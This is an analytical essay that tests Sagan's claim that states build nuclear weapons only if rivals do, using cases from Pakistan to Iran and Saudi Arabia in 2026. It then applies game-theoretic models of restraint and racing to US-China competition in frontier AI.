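Pakistan seems to fit the argument much better. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then foreign minister, said that if India built the bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to get one too. India tested on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 May.

Pakistan's programme began more than two years before India's 1974 test. In January 1972, President Bhutto gathered his scientists and asked them for a bomb. India's army had just defeated Pakistan and helped East Pakistan break away as Bangladesh. In 1974 Bhutto said that if Pakistan were satisfied with its conventional armaments, it would not divert "vast resources" to a nuclear programme (quoted in Debs and Monteiro, *Nuclear Politics*, 2016). He had a reason to say this, since he wanted the United States to resume arms sales, but the remark is consistent with his having asked for a bomb soon after the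 defeat.

If fear of India's army was enough to make Pakistan start its nuclear programme, Indian nuclear restraint might not have stopped it. Pakistan would then have preferred both countries having nuclear weapons to neither having them.

The idea that rivals respond in kind explains Pakistan's decision to test a bomb better than its decision to build one. By most accounts Pakistan could make a bomb by the late 1980s, but it did not test one until after India's tests in 1998.

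### Israel's neighbours

Sagan says that each state would like to be the only nuclear power in its region but cannot expect to be. Israel has been its region's only nuclear power since about 1967, when most outside analysts think it had its first weapons. It has never confirmed having them.

Some neighbours of nuclear-armed states did try to acquire the bomb. *Nuclear Logics*, by the political scientist Etel Solingen, compares nine countries in two regions. It finds that renouncing the bomb has been the norm in East Asia since the late 1960s, with North Korea as the exception. It finds the opposite pattern in the Middle East, where Iran, Iraq, Israel and Libya all came under suspicion of seeking nuclear weapons and Egypt has been the exception in recent decades.

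The Middle Eastern programmes were not necessarily reactions to Israel's. Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, suggests that Iraq under Saddam Hussein may be the only state that sought the bomb mainly for expansionist reasons. An arsenal could have kept outside powers away while Iraq attacked its neighbours. Iran had fought Iraq for most of the 1980s. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran stopped its organised weapons work in autumn 2003, a few months after the United States overthrew Saddam. That timing fits the neighbour argument if Iran's main concern was Iraq. But by then Iran also had American troops on its border, and an opposition group had exposed its enrichment plant at Natanz the year before. Israel's arsenal cannot explain the change, because Israel had it both before and after 2003.

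Egypt is the hardest case for the "only if" claim. President Nasser threatened in 1960 to invade if Israel was making a bomb, and Egypt fought Israel in 1967 and 1973. His successor, Anwar Sadat, broke with the Soviet Union in the 1970s and never received an American nuclear guarantee. Yet Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979 and ratified the NPT in 1981, although Israel kept its weapons and did not join the NPT.

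A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that Israel was no longer a rival after the peace treaty. But this changes the argument's claim, because Egypt's restraint would then have depended on Israel's intentions and the return of the Sinai peninsula rather than on whether Israel had the bomb. Egypt also had little nuclear industry, so it may have given up less than Japan or Sweden would have.

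### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

China's 1964 test also affected East Asia. That December, Japan's new prime minister, Eisaku Satō, told the American ambassador that it was common sense to have nuclear weapons if the other side had them. The next month President Johnson assured him that the United States would defend Japan, and Satō later declared that Japan would not make or possess nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. A lack of material does not explain Japan's restraint, because it owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Europe. That is enough for 5,000 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each.

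South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Nixon had withdrawn about 20,000 American troops, rather than when China first tested a nuclear weapon. Washington stopped the programme with threats about reactor fuel and promises about the remaining troops.

Taiwan's government began secret work on nuclear weapons within a few years of the Chinese test. The United States made it stop in the 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist defected and described the programme. By 1988 Taiwan had no formal American guarantee, because the United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan when it recognised the government in Beijing.

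North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 and had tested six by September 2017. East Asia Forum's *What explains nuclear choices in East Asia* (2017) observed that successive nationalist leaders in Japan and South Korea had maintained nuclear restraint throughout, contrary to predictions of a nuclear domino effect.

All three cases count against "only if" taken literally, but they also suggest that a rival's bomb put pressure on states to respond, even though something else restrained them. Satō raised the subject of nuclear weapons because of China, Taiwan started a weapons program, and South Korea did the same when its protector began to leave.

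### Protection, pressure, trade and reputation

An American promise of protection is the most obvious possible reason for a state to hold back, and Japan is the best evidence for it. Satō raised the subject of a Japanese bomb and dropped it after receiving such a promise. Knopf notes that allies fear both abandonment and being dragged into a war they do not want. He suggests that a formal treaty, close economic ties and troops on the ally's territory, among other things, should make a promise more credible. The troops act as a tripwire because an invader would have to fight Americans from the first day.

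France is the weakest case for this explanation because it built a bomb despite having an American guarantee through NATO. In 1959, de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether future presidents would risk American cities for Berlin, Brussels and Paris. This doubt was reasonable, but Sagan points out that West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway had as much reason for it and did not build bombs. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France started secret weapons research in December 1954, before the 1956 Suez crisis that is usually said to have driven France to the bomb. Britain also had to withdraw from Suez, even though it already had the bomb.

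A guarantee to one country can also frighten another. Knopf distinguishes positive assurances, or promises to defend a state, from negative ones, or promises not to use nuclear weapons against it. If the United States makes its nuclear weapons seem more usable to reassure Seoul, its promise not to use them elsewhere becomes harder to believe.

Pressure by a great power explains Taiwan's restraint better than a security guarantee does. Taiwan depended on the United States for arms and reactor fuel, and American officials knew what its scientists were doing. Such pressure can easily fail, as it did with Pakistan. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment programme, but restored it on a large scale after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and Pakistan became the route for arming the resistance. Pakistan kept enriching uranium. A great power with several aims in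 a region may give up non-proliferation for another.

Solingen looks instead at who governs and how they expect to stay in power. Governments that depend on exporters, bankers and foreign investors avoid the bomb because they have a lot to lose from sanctions, while those that depend on protected industries, the armed forces and nationalist feeling have less to lose and may welcome a confrontation. In its summary of her argument, the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, describes the second type as having a large techno-industrial bureaucracy, pervasive nationalist myths and spending that escapes budgetary control. Her theory accounts for the contrast between East Asia and the Middle East without considering which states had a nuclear rival. It also fits Egypt, where Sadat opened the economy to foreign investment in the same years that he made peace.

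South Korea in the 1970s is a difficult case for Solingen's theory, under which leaders who stake their rule on exports should forgo the bomb. President Park Chung-hee staked his rule on exports but still started a bomb programme. India, too, had been opening its economy for seven years when it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Dependence on trade may restrain leaders mainly by making foreign threats more effective. If so, Park's reliance on exports explains why he gave way to Washington, though it did not stop him from starting the programme.

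Sagan's norms model treats nuclear weapons as symbols. He compares them to national airlines, which some poor countries own because a modern state is supposed to have one. In the 1960s, a nuclear test admitted a country to an exclusive club. By the 1990s, he argues, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had made joining it the respectable choice, and the recent candidates for the nuclear club were North Korea, Iran and Iraq.

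His best case is Ukraine, which became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil and a nuclear-armed Russia next door. Support for keeping the weapons rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993. But in July 1990, while seeking independence from Moscow, the Ukrainian parliament had promised by 355 votes to 4 not to keep, make or acquire such weapons. Anyone who wanted to keep them had to argue for breaking that promise. The parliament voted to join the NPT in November 1994, and the last warheads left in 1996.

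Ukraine never had the codes to launch the weapons, and it also faced the threat of economic isolation and received American money to dismantle them. Sagan replies that the norm made the threats more believable and the money easier to accept. That is plausible, but it means the norm's effect can't be measured separately from the effects of the threats and the money. The norm failed badly in South Asia, where crowds celebrated the 1998 nuclear tests even though the treaty had more members than ever.

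None of the four explanations covers all the cases, and several usually operate at once. A security guarantee gives the protector something to threaten to withdraw, as South Korea discovered, and an export economy makes that threat more frightening. All four can keep a state from building the bomb even when its rival has one. They may therefore also explain restraint in regions where no rival was armed, and the neighbour argument may have wrongly credited that restraint to the neighbours' own.

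### A threat and a safe opportunity

Like the security model, Debs and Monteiro emphasise danger, but they add that building a bomb is itself dangerous because an enemy that learns of the programme may attack before the weapon is ready. In their account, a state therefore builds a bomb only if it faces a serious threat that no reliable ally addresses and can finish the work without provoking a preventive war.

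As an invented example, suppose B would lose 10 units of security if its rival A got the bomb. If A is weak, B would lose only 4 by bombing A's plants, so it attacks. If A has a strong army or a powerful ally, B would lose 15 by attacking, so it lets the programme continue. Now suppose the bomb would be worth 8 to A and the programme would cost 3. If A is strong, it builds the bomb. If A is weak, it still wants the bomb but expects to lose the plants and gain nothing, so it either doesn't start or tries to build in secret.

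An ally makes it safer for A to build a bomb, because B would have more to lose by attacking, but it also makes the bomb less valuable to A. If a firm guarantee cuts that value from 8 to 2, the programme is no longer worthwhile. A half-hearted ally is therefore the worst kind for non-proliferation, because it may protect the programme without removing A's reason for it.

The sixteen countries with case studies in *Nuclear Politics* fit this pattern. Debs and Monteiro class eight of them as loose allies of a great power. Six of those built the bomb (China, Israel, India, South Africa, North Korea and Pakistan), while Sweden and Taiwan did not. Of the other eight, which had either a close ally or no significant one, only the Soviet Union and France built it. These proportions are limited evidence, since the sixteen are not a random sample, and knowing that a country built the bomb makes it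 easier to call its ally "loose".

This account explains why Israel's nuclear monopoly has lasted. Iraq had a reason to build a bomb but no safe opportunity, and Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007. North Korea was able to build a bomb because it had artillery in range of Seoul and China's backing.

In Sagan's account, states hold back because they expect a rival to match their bomb. This is usually the strongest part of the neighbour argument, but it is weaker when a country can prevent its rivals from matching it. That country can have the monopoly it wants, and no treaty based on mutual restraint offers it anything better. Inspections may even help it, because it can use reports on where its rivals keep their uranium to choose targets.

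### When an ally's promise replaces a neighbour's restraint

Defenders of the neighbour argument can reply that Japan and South Korea abstain because an American guarantee gives them the safety that a neighbour's restraint would otherwise have provided. Sagan's own statement of the security model includes this exception. The amended claim is that a state abstains if its rivals do or if a nuclear ally credibly protects it, and otherwise builds the bomb.

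In the first assurance game, a state whose rival had the bomb got 2 from matching it and 0 from going without. Suppose that a guarantee makes going without worth 3 if the ally would keep its word and still 0 if it would not. Let q be the probability, in the state's judgement, that the ally would. Restraint is then at least as good when

3q ≥ 2, so q ≥ 2/3.

A state that relies on an ally's nuclear arsenal still needs trust, but in its ally instead of its rival. IAEA inspectors can confirm that a reactor's fuel is all present, but nobody can inspect a future president's willingness to fight. With this amendment, security can still explain restraint, but the treaty has a much smaller role in the explanation. Sagan's inference that the great powers' arsenals hardly matter to non-nuclear states is also wrong for states that rely on one of them.

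The amended claim can be tested only if one decides what makes a guarantee credible before looking at what the client did. If a guarantee were called credible wherever the client abstained and doubtful wherever the client built a bomb, De Gaulle's doubts would explain France, Satō's confidence would explain Japan, and no possible case would count against the theory. The table uses the simplest of the criteria in Knopf's list, a defence treaty with a nuclear power that covers the rival in question.

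| State and period | Nuclear-armed rival | Defence treaty | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1964–98 | China | no | build | built |
| Pakistan, 1974–98 | India | no, US pacts covered communist attack | build | built |
| Taiwan, 1980–88 | China | no | build | secret work, which the US stopped |
| Japan since 1964 | China | yes | abstain | abstained |
| South Korea since 2006 | North Korea | yes | abstain | abstained |
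| France, 1954–60 | Soviet Union | yes | abstain | built |
| Sweden, 1949–72 | Soviet Union | no | build | explored a bomb, then gave it up |
| Egypt since 1976 | Israel | no | build | abstained |
| Vietnam since 1991 | China | no | build | abstained |

The claim can be refuted, and it fails as a strict rule. Five of the nine cases in the table roughly fit it and four do not. One clear exception is enough to disprove an "if and only if" claim, but the count itself means little because these are the cases people argue about, not a sample.

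Limited means help explain why some states without a security guarantee did not build a bomb. Vietnam fought China in 1979 and lost its Soviet protector twelve years later, but it has never had the industry to build one. Egypt's means were also modest. Sweden is much harder to explain because it had both the scientists and the reactors. The Swedes probably privately expected American help in a war. But if private expectations count as guarantees, almost any state that abstained can be said to have had one.

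The evidence supports a much weaker claim than Sagan's. States with a nuclear-armed rival and no protector have been more likely to try for the bomb than those with a protector. A state may also start a weapons program when its protector begins to leave, as South Korea did.

### Iran after two wars

For decades, Iran has not built a nuclear weapon, even though its rival Israel has them. Its situation changed in 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked it. According to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, they struck nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow that June, and in the first weeks of the 2026 war they hit Natanz again and fired projectiles near the Bushehr power plant. The strikes of 28 February 2026 killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious decree against nuclear weapons. His son Mojtaba succeeded him.

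On 18 June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, but they missed its 60-day deadline for a final agreement, which expired on 17 August. In September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran was still committed to the late leader's decree and had not decided whether to leave the NPT. He said the decision would depend on how Washington behaved, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

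Members of parliament were less patient. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* describes a statement that gave four main reasons for leaving: international bodies had not protected Iran's plants, enemies had attacked the plants and killed Iranian scientists, Iran had not received the benefits the treaty promised, and inspections had been a cover for spying. The lawmakers wrote that accepting maximum supervision had brought "not the slightest security for the Iranian nation".

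None of these grounds is that a neighbour has acquired the bomb. The statement treats the treaty as a bargain in which a member gives up the bomb in return for security and technology, which is closer to the trade reading than to Sagan's. Because the statement is meant to justify leaving, it may overstate its grievances, but the complaint about inspections is a serious objection to the neighbour argument. If a government believes that openness helps its enemies choose targets, the inspections that reassure its neighbours make it feel less safe.

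The calls to leave the treaty grew louder in the autumn. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) reports that on 24 October the hardline Paydari Front demanded withdrawal and said the wars had proved Iran's need for a nuclear deterrent. The article was written for the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group hostile to the Iranian government. A week after the Front's demand, Rezaei told state television that it was unclear whether Iran would stay in the treaty after another war. But Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on parliament's national security committee, warned that leaving would suggest Iran was moving towards a bomb and give other countries a reason to act against it.

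On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints Iran's supreme leader, called a review of the country's membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and of its military doctrine an "unavoidable necessity" (Naharnet, *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty*, 2026). Eleven days later the foreign ministry's spokesman said that the ministry had not heard of any decision to withdraw and that Iran was still a party for the time being (TASS, *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*).

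The supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, has the final say. Gulf News' *Unseen for nine months* reports that in early December an influential group of clerics in Qom recognised him as a *marja*, a senior authority qualified to issue religious rulings. That would make it easier for him to replace or confirm his father's decree. He has not appeared in public since the war began, and nobody outside his circle knows which he would prefer.

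Debs and Monteiro's account fits Iran's position well. The attacks have strengthened Iran's reasons to want a bomb and shown how dangerous it would be to build one. Withdrawing from the treaty would invite another attack during the three-month notice period, so an Iranian government that had decided on a bomb would do better to stay in and work in secret. Iran's continued membership therefore doesn't show that it has decided against a bomb.

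### Saudi Arabia's promise to match Iran

Saudi Arabia has come closer than any other government to saying publicly that it would respond to a rival's bomb by getting its own. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said his country would get nuclear weapons if Iran did. Sanger and Broad, in *Nuclear non-proliferation*, write that other Saudi officials have issued similar warnings or talked of becoming a "threshold" state that could build a weapon at short notice.

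Saudi Arabia's promise to match a rival's bomb applies only to Iran. Israel is closer, has had the bomb for decades, and has no diplomatic relations with Saudi Arabia, yet Saudi leaders have not treated its arsenal as a reason to build their own. Governments evidently react less to the bomb itself than to what they expect the rival to do with it.

Saudi Arabia has since improved its position through two agreements. On 17 September 2025 it signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons but has not clearly said whether the agreement covers them. On 22 July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Sanger and Broad report that American firms would build two reactors, that the agreement could allow enrichment in Saudi Arabia after two years, and that Riyadh would not have to accept the Additional Protocol. The agreement then went to Congress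 for review. President Trump said the next day that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia's recognising Israel under the Abraham Accords.

Defenders of the US-Saudi nuclear deal say American involvement would prevent diversion. The Indian Express' *US-Saudi deal, and new nuclear model for West Asia* describes a plan in which the United States would control and monitor enrichment. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Sanger and Broad quote, replies that Saudi Arabia could nationalise the plant and use it to make a bomb.

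An enrichment plant would make the crown prince's threat to match an Iranian bomb more believable. Saudi Arabia now has no quick way to do so except by obtaining a bomb from Pakistan, so Iran could expect a long head start. A plant would shorten that head start, which by the logic of the repeated game should make Iran more cautious. But it would also bring Saudi Arabia closer to a bomb whether or not Iran built one, and Iran and Israel would both have to allow for that. An Israeli official called enrichment the most dangerous part of the Saudi-US agreement (Salem, Shalev and Gharagozlou, 2026, *Saudi-US nuclear deal sparks fear of arms race across the Middle East*).

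Ali Zeinivand, a spokesman for Iran's interior ministry, said that Iran would have more freedom of action than anyone else in a regional arms race. He may only have been trying to sound confident. But if his government believes this, it does not accept that a region full of nuclear powers would be worse for everyone, and the neighbour argument works only if every rival accepts that.

### The debate in South Korea

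South Korea could most easily provide a clear test of the amended claim. It has the reactors, the engineers and a hostile neighbour with a growing arsenal, and polls have regularly found that most of its citizens favour a national bomb. Respondents risk nothing by saying so, but a government that built one would put both foreign trade and the American alliance at risk.

President Yoon Suk Yeol said in January 2023 that South Korea might build nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat worsened. Washington responded that April by promising closer consultation on nuclear planning and visits by its missile submarines, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT. Park had obtained a promise about troops in much the same way in the 1970s. Outsiders can't easily tell whether fear led either president to consider a bomb or whether he mentioned one to get a better guarantee, and both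 may have been true.

If American troops left South Korea while North Korea kept its weapons, the amended claim implies that South Korea would build a bomb. South Korea has the means to do so, so a lack of means couldn't explain continued restraint. Restraint would instead suggest that trade or the treaty's norms mattered more than the American guarantee. If South Korea did build a bomb, that would be weaker evidence for the claim than it seems, because the United States would also have given up much of its power to prevent one when it withdrew.

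## Whether rivals in frontier AI face the same choices

The neighbour argument can apply to technologies other than nuclear weapons. It requires only rivals, a technology that each would like to have alone, and a fear of what would follow if they all had it. Many people now describe frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, in similar terms. They usually have in mind the United States and China pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

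The preference premise has some official support in Washington. President Trump has made clear that he does not want to share America's technological lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The reaction premise also looks plausible. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

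The joint-loss premise is harder to judge, because nobody knows how dangerous superintelligence would be, even to the country that built it.

### When the builder is also in danger

A government that builds a nuclear bomb still decides whether to use it. Many AI researchers fear that superintelligence could bring a loss of control, meaning that people could no longer constrain the system, even if it acted in ways they never intended. That would be a disaster for both the builder and its rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome.

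Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to each state, winning the race 6, losing it 0, and a loss of control −10 to both. Let q be the chance that building ends in a loss of control. A state that builds while its rival restrains then gets, on average,

6(1 − q) − 10q = 6 − 16q.

This falls below 4 once q exceeds 1/8. If both build and each is equally likely to win, each gets 3(1 − q) − 10q, or 3 − 13q. A state that restrains while its rival builds gets −10q, because staying out of the race does not protect it from the result.

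| Chance of losing control (q) | Both restrain | Build alone | Both build | Restrain alone | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 5.2 | 2.35 | −0.5 | prisoner's dilemma | none is high enough |
| 10% | 4 | 4.4 | 1.7 | −1 | prisoner's dilemma | none is high enough |
| 20% | 4 | 2.8 | 0.4 | −2 | assurance game | 0.67 |
| 30% | 4 | 1.2 | −0.9 | −3 | assurance game | 0.43 |

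Two governments with the same values but different estimates of q are therefore playing different games. Suppose A's advisers put q at 5 per cent and B's put it at 20 per cent. B would hold back if it were at least two-thirds sure that A would too. But A would build even if inspectors proved that B had stopped, and B, knowing this, would build as well. More information about B's data centres would not change the outcome, because A would build whatever B did.

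New evidence about the danger might help if it raised A's estimate above 12.5 per cent. An enforceable agreement might also help, since even A prefers joint restraint to a race. A would gain only 1.2 by building alone, so an expected penalty larger than that would stop it.

Each government also has to guess the other's estimate of the danger, much as the states in Baliga and Sjöström's model had to guess each other's costs. Asking may not help, because a state that wants its rival to stop has a reason to exaggerate the danger whatever it believes. The rival may therefore discount even a sincere warning.

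Roussel and colleagues argue that people's estimates of the danger are rising. They cite a 2023 letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Both are weak evidence of what governments believe. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and wants superintelligence prohibited until it is safe.

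### Other differences between AI and the bomb

A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but military and civilian AI are harder to separate because the same general-purpose model can write commercial software and help plan a cyberattack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, so a country could give up the project and keep the rest. Their argument is more plausible for a secret military programme than for a company whose next commercial model might turn out to be far more capable than expected. If restraint meant losing so many civilian benefits that joint restraint was worth only 2, a state would hold back only when q was above 25 per cent.

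Advocates of racing also expect much more from superintelligence than a regional nuclear monopoly has given Israel. For superintelligence to bring what Katzke and Futerman call a decisive military advantage, its capabilities would have to advance too fast for rivals' own projects to keep up, and it would have to defeat the nuclear deterrents of other great powers. If neither happened, winning might be worth 4.5 instead of 6, and a state would match its rival's restraint once q was above about 3.4 per cent. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

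A state with nuclear weapons can be deterred by a rival that builds its own a few years later. On a common view of AI, a rival that far behind would be too late to deter the leader. The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a supporter of this view: "There's no mutually assured destruction. They win and you lose." If this view is right, the repeated game no longer gives a state that wants a monopoly any reason for restraint.

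But a rival might catch up by theft. A spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could save years of work. Poor security shortens the leader's head start, so it should encourage restraint by the logic of the repeated game, but it also gives more people access to a dangerous model.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes the head start in a model of two states that have agreed to restraint. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race 2, and losing one 0. If the other side detects a violation quickly, the violator has about an even chance of winning, so it gains nothing by cheating, even with no risk of disaster. If a hidden head start raises that chance to 80 per cent, cheating is worth 1.6 before counting the risk of disaster, and it remains the better choice unless that risk exceeds 37.5 per cent.

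Governments decide whether to build nuclear weapons, but private firms build most frontier AI. American firms compete with each other as well as with China, so an American president who wanted to offer China restraint would first have to restrain those firms. Governments would have to regulate firms even for much smaller steps. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the American and Chinese governments could warn each other about serious incidents, both would need rules requiring firms to report them.

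### Models in which caution slows the racers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman offered an early formal model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its assumptions. Each developer has a capability c, the speed at which it could work without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. More safety makes disaster less likely but slows the work, so a developer's score is c − s. The developer with the highest score wins, but a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

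Suppose the winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, and each side's score is its capability minus its safety level. A's capability is 0.8, B's is 0.5, and losing the race is as bad as a disaster. B will cut its safety level almost to zero for any chance of winning, which brings its score close to 0.5. A can match that score with a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If B's capability rises to 0.7, A must cut its safety level to 0.1 to match B's score, and the risk rises to 90 per cent. If losing safely were instead worth half as much as winning, B would have less reason to risk disaster. With the original capabilities, A could then keep its safety level at 0.6, and the risk would fall to 40 per cent.

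The danger in this model grows as the racers get closer, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a close race can also be safer. In their model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology and decide in each period whether to deploy the most powerful version they can, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −e, where e, between 0 and 1, measures the enmity between the states. A state that is far behind or doesn't much mind losing waits until it catches up. A capable state that is slightly behind a bitter enemy takes more risks, because it can't win otherwise, and becomes more careful if it catches up.

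In this model, making the technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt carries a risk of disaster below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind can hold back, and above 20 per cent the leader can too. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would start deploying.

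Neither of these models includes an agreed moratorium as an option. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, published in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, each of two states can race, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, or pause and avoid the risk. If the harm from a catastrophe is great enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the harm is small enough, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the states may be in an assurance game, or the leader may pause while the state behind it races. This last outcome is a problem for the neighbour argument, because the leader's restraint gives the other state an opportunity instead of a reason to reciprocate.

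Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a bargain for unequal rivals that resembles the one in the NPT. The weaker state agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries with it. The bargain needs no outside enforcer, but when being first is very valuable, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

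### Stopping if, and only if, the rival stops

Sagan's phrase about neighbours has an almost exact counterpart in a model of AI firms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until each chooses to stop for good. Further development raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop "if and only if its rival stops as well".

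A firm that expects its rival's technology to stay where it is weighs the profit from further work against the risk of disaster. If another month of work would raise its future profits by 2 per cent, it keeps going until the risk reaches 2 per cent a month. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond this point. When each would find out only after a long enough delay, both may keep going until disaster occurs.

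The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts its rival, which may be irrational and never stop. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or never stop. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. Faster detection can make matters worse at moderate levels of trust, because each firm would like to see the other stop first. This temptation to wait is missing from the neighbour argument, in which earlier warning is an advantage.

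*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of that research. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research. Suppose profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms raced and by 10 per cent if both paced. Both would be better off pacing if the added risk from racing was equivalent to more than 10 per cent a year, but each may still race if it expects the other to. Among the equilibria the paper studies, only racing occurs when the risk is low, only pacing when it is high, and either can occur in between.

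Faster safety research encourages restraint in this model because a firm has a reason to wait if the research will soon make a more advanced system safe. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a safer technology could instead encourage recklessness, since a state has a reason to deploy the system that is ready today if research makes it somewhat safer.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities before releasing them. They think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but the firms in their model lose only profits in a disaster. Governments that also cared about their citizens' lives would have more reason to stop.

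### Does a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the scale of the danger will not restrain rivals once a race is under way. In his model, the state that comes second gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe harms both states whoever causes it. A state therefore faces the same catastrophe whether it deploys or waits, so the danger does not affect its choice. A worse catastrophe only enlarges what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which states deploy even though they expect a net loss.

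The earlier example has this feature too. If B is certain to build, A gets 3 − 13q by building and −10q by restraining. The difference is 3 − 3q, so building is better at any q below 100 per cent. Making a loss of control a hundred times worse would not change that difference, because A would face the same danger either way.

This is persuasive for a state that is sure its rival will build. But if the rival might hold back, building would create a danger that might not otherwise exist. Tan himself draws this contrast with *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race begins. In their model, joint restraint becomes stable when the expected harm from an AI that does not do what its makers intend exceeds the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General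 Intelligence*, also found that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

The cancellation also depends on the second racer adding no danger. Suppose one project would have a 20 per cent chance of a loss of control, but two hurried projects would have a 40 per cent chance between them. A then gets −2.2 if it joins the race and −2 if it stays out, so it does better to hold back even though B is building. Competition could have this effect if it makes developers cut their precautions, as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

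Katzke and Futerman reach a more hopeful conclusion than Tan by starting from the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system strong enough to defeat great powers would also be catastrophic if nobody could control it, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. They argue that states that understand these risks face a "trust dilemma", their name for an assurance game.

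The paper's two illustrations are both assurance games, but they require very different amounts of trust. In the first, the United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would too. In the payoff table, read in the order that fits the paper's description, joint restraint is worth 10, building alone 2, joint building 1, and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a country that is more than 11 per cent confident its rival will do the same.

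### Restraint through fear of sabotage

A state that prefers a monopoly may still hold back if it expects rivals to stop it from getting one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from a covert cyberattack to a missile strike on its data centres. They claim that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

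In the example, a government that puts q at 5 per cent expects 5.2 from building alone. If a sabotaged project is worth nothing, a chance of sabotage above 23 per cent makes joint restraint better. Rivals don't need to trust each other or agree about the dangers of AI for this form of restraint.

Katzke and Futerman treat the same threat as one of the main dangers of a race. A state falling behind might gamble that it could destroy the leader's data centres without starting a full-scale war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the arrangement would need care, and suggest clear rules for escalation, data centres far from cities, and more transparency about what happens inside them. That transparency could also help an enemy choose targets, as nuclear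 inspections could.

### Governments and critics that do not want to stop

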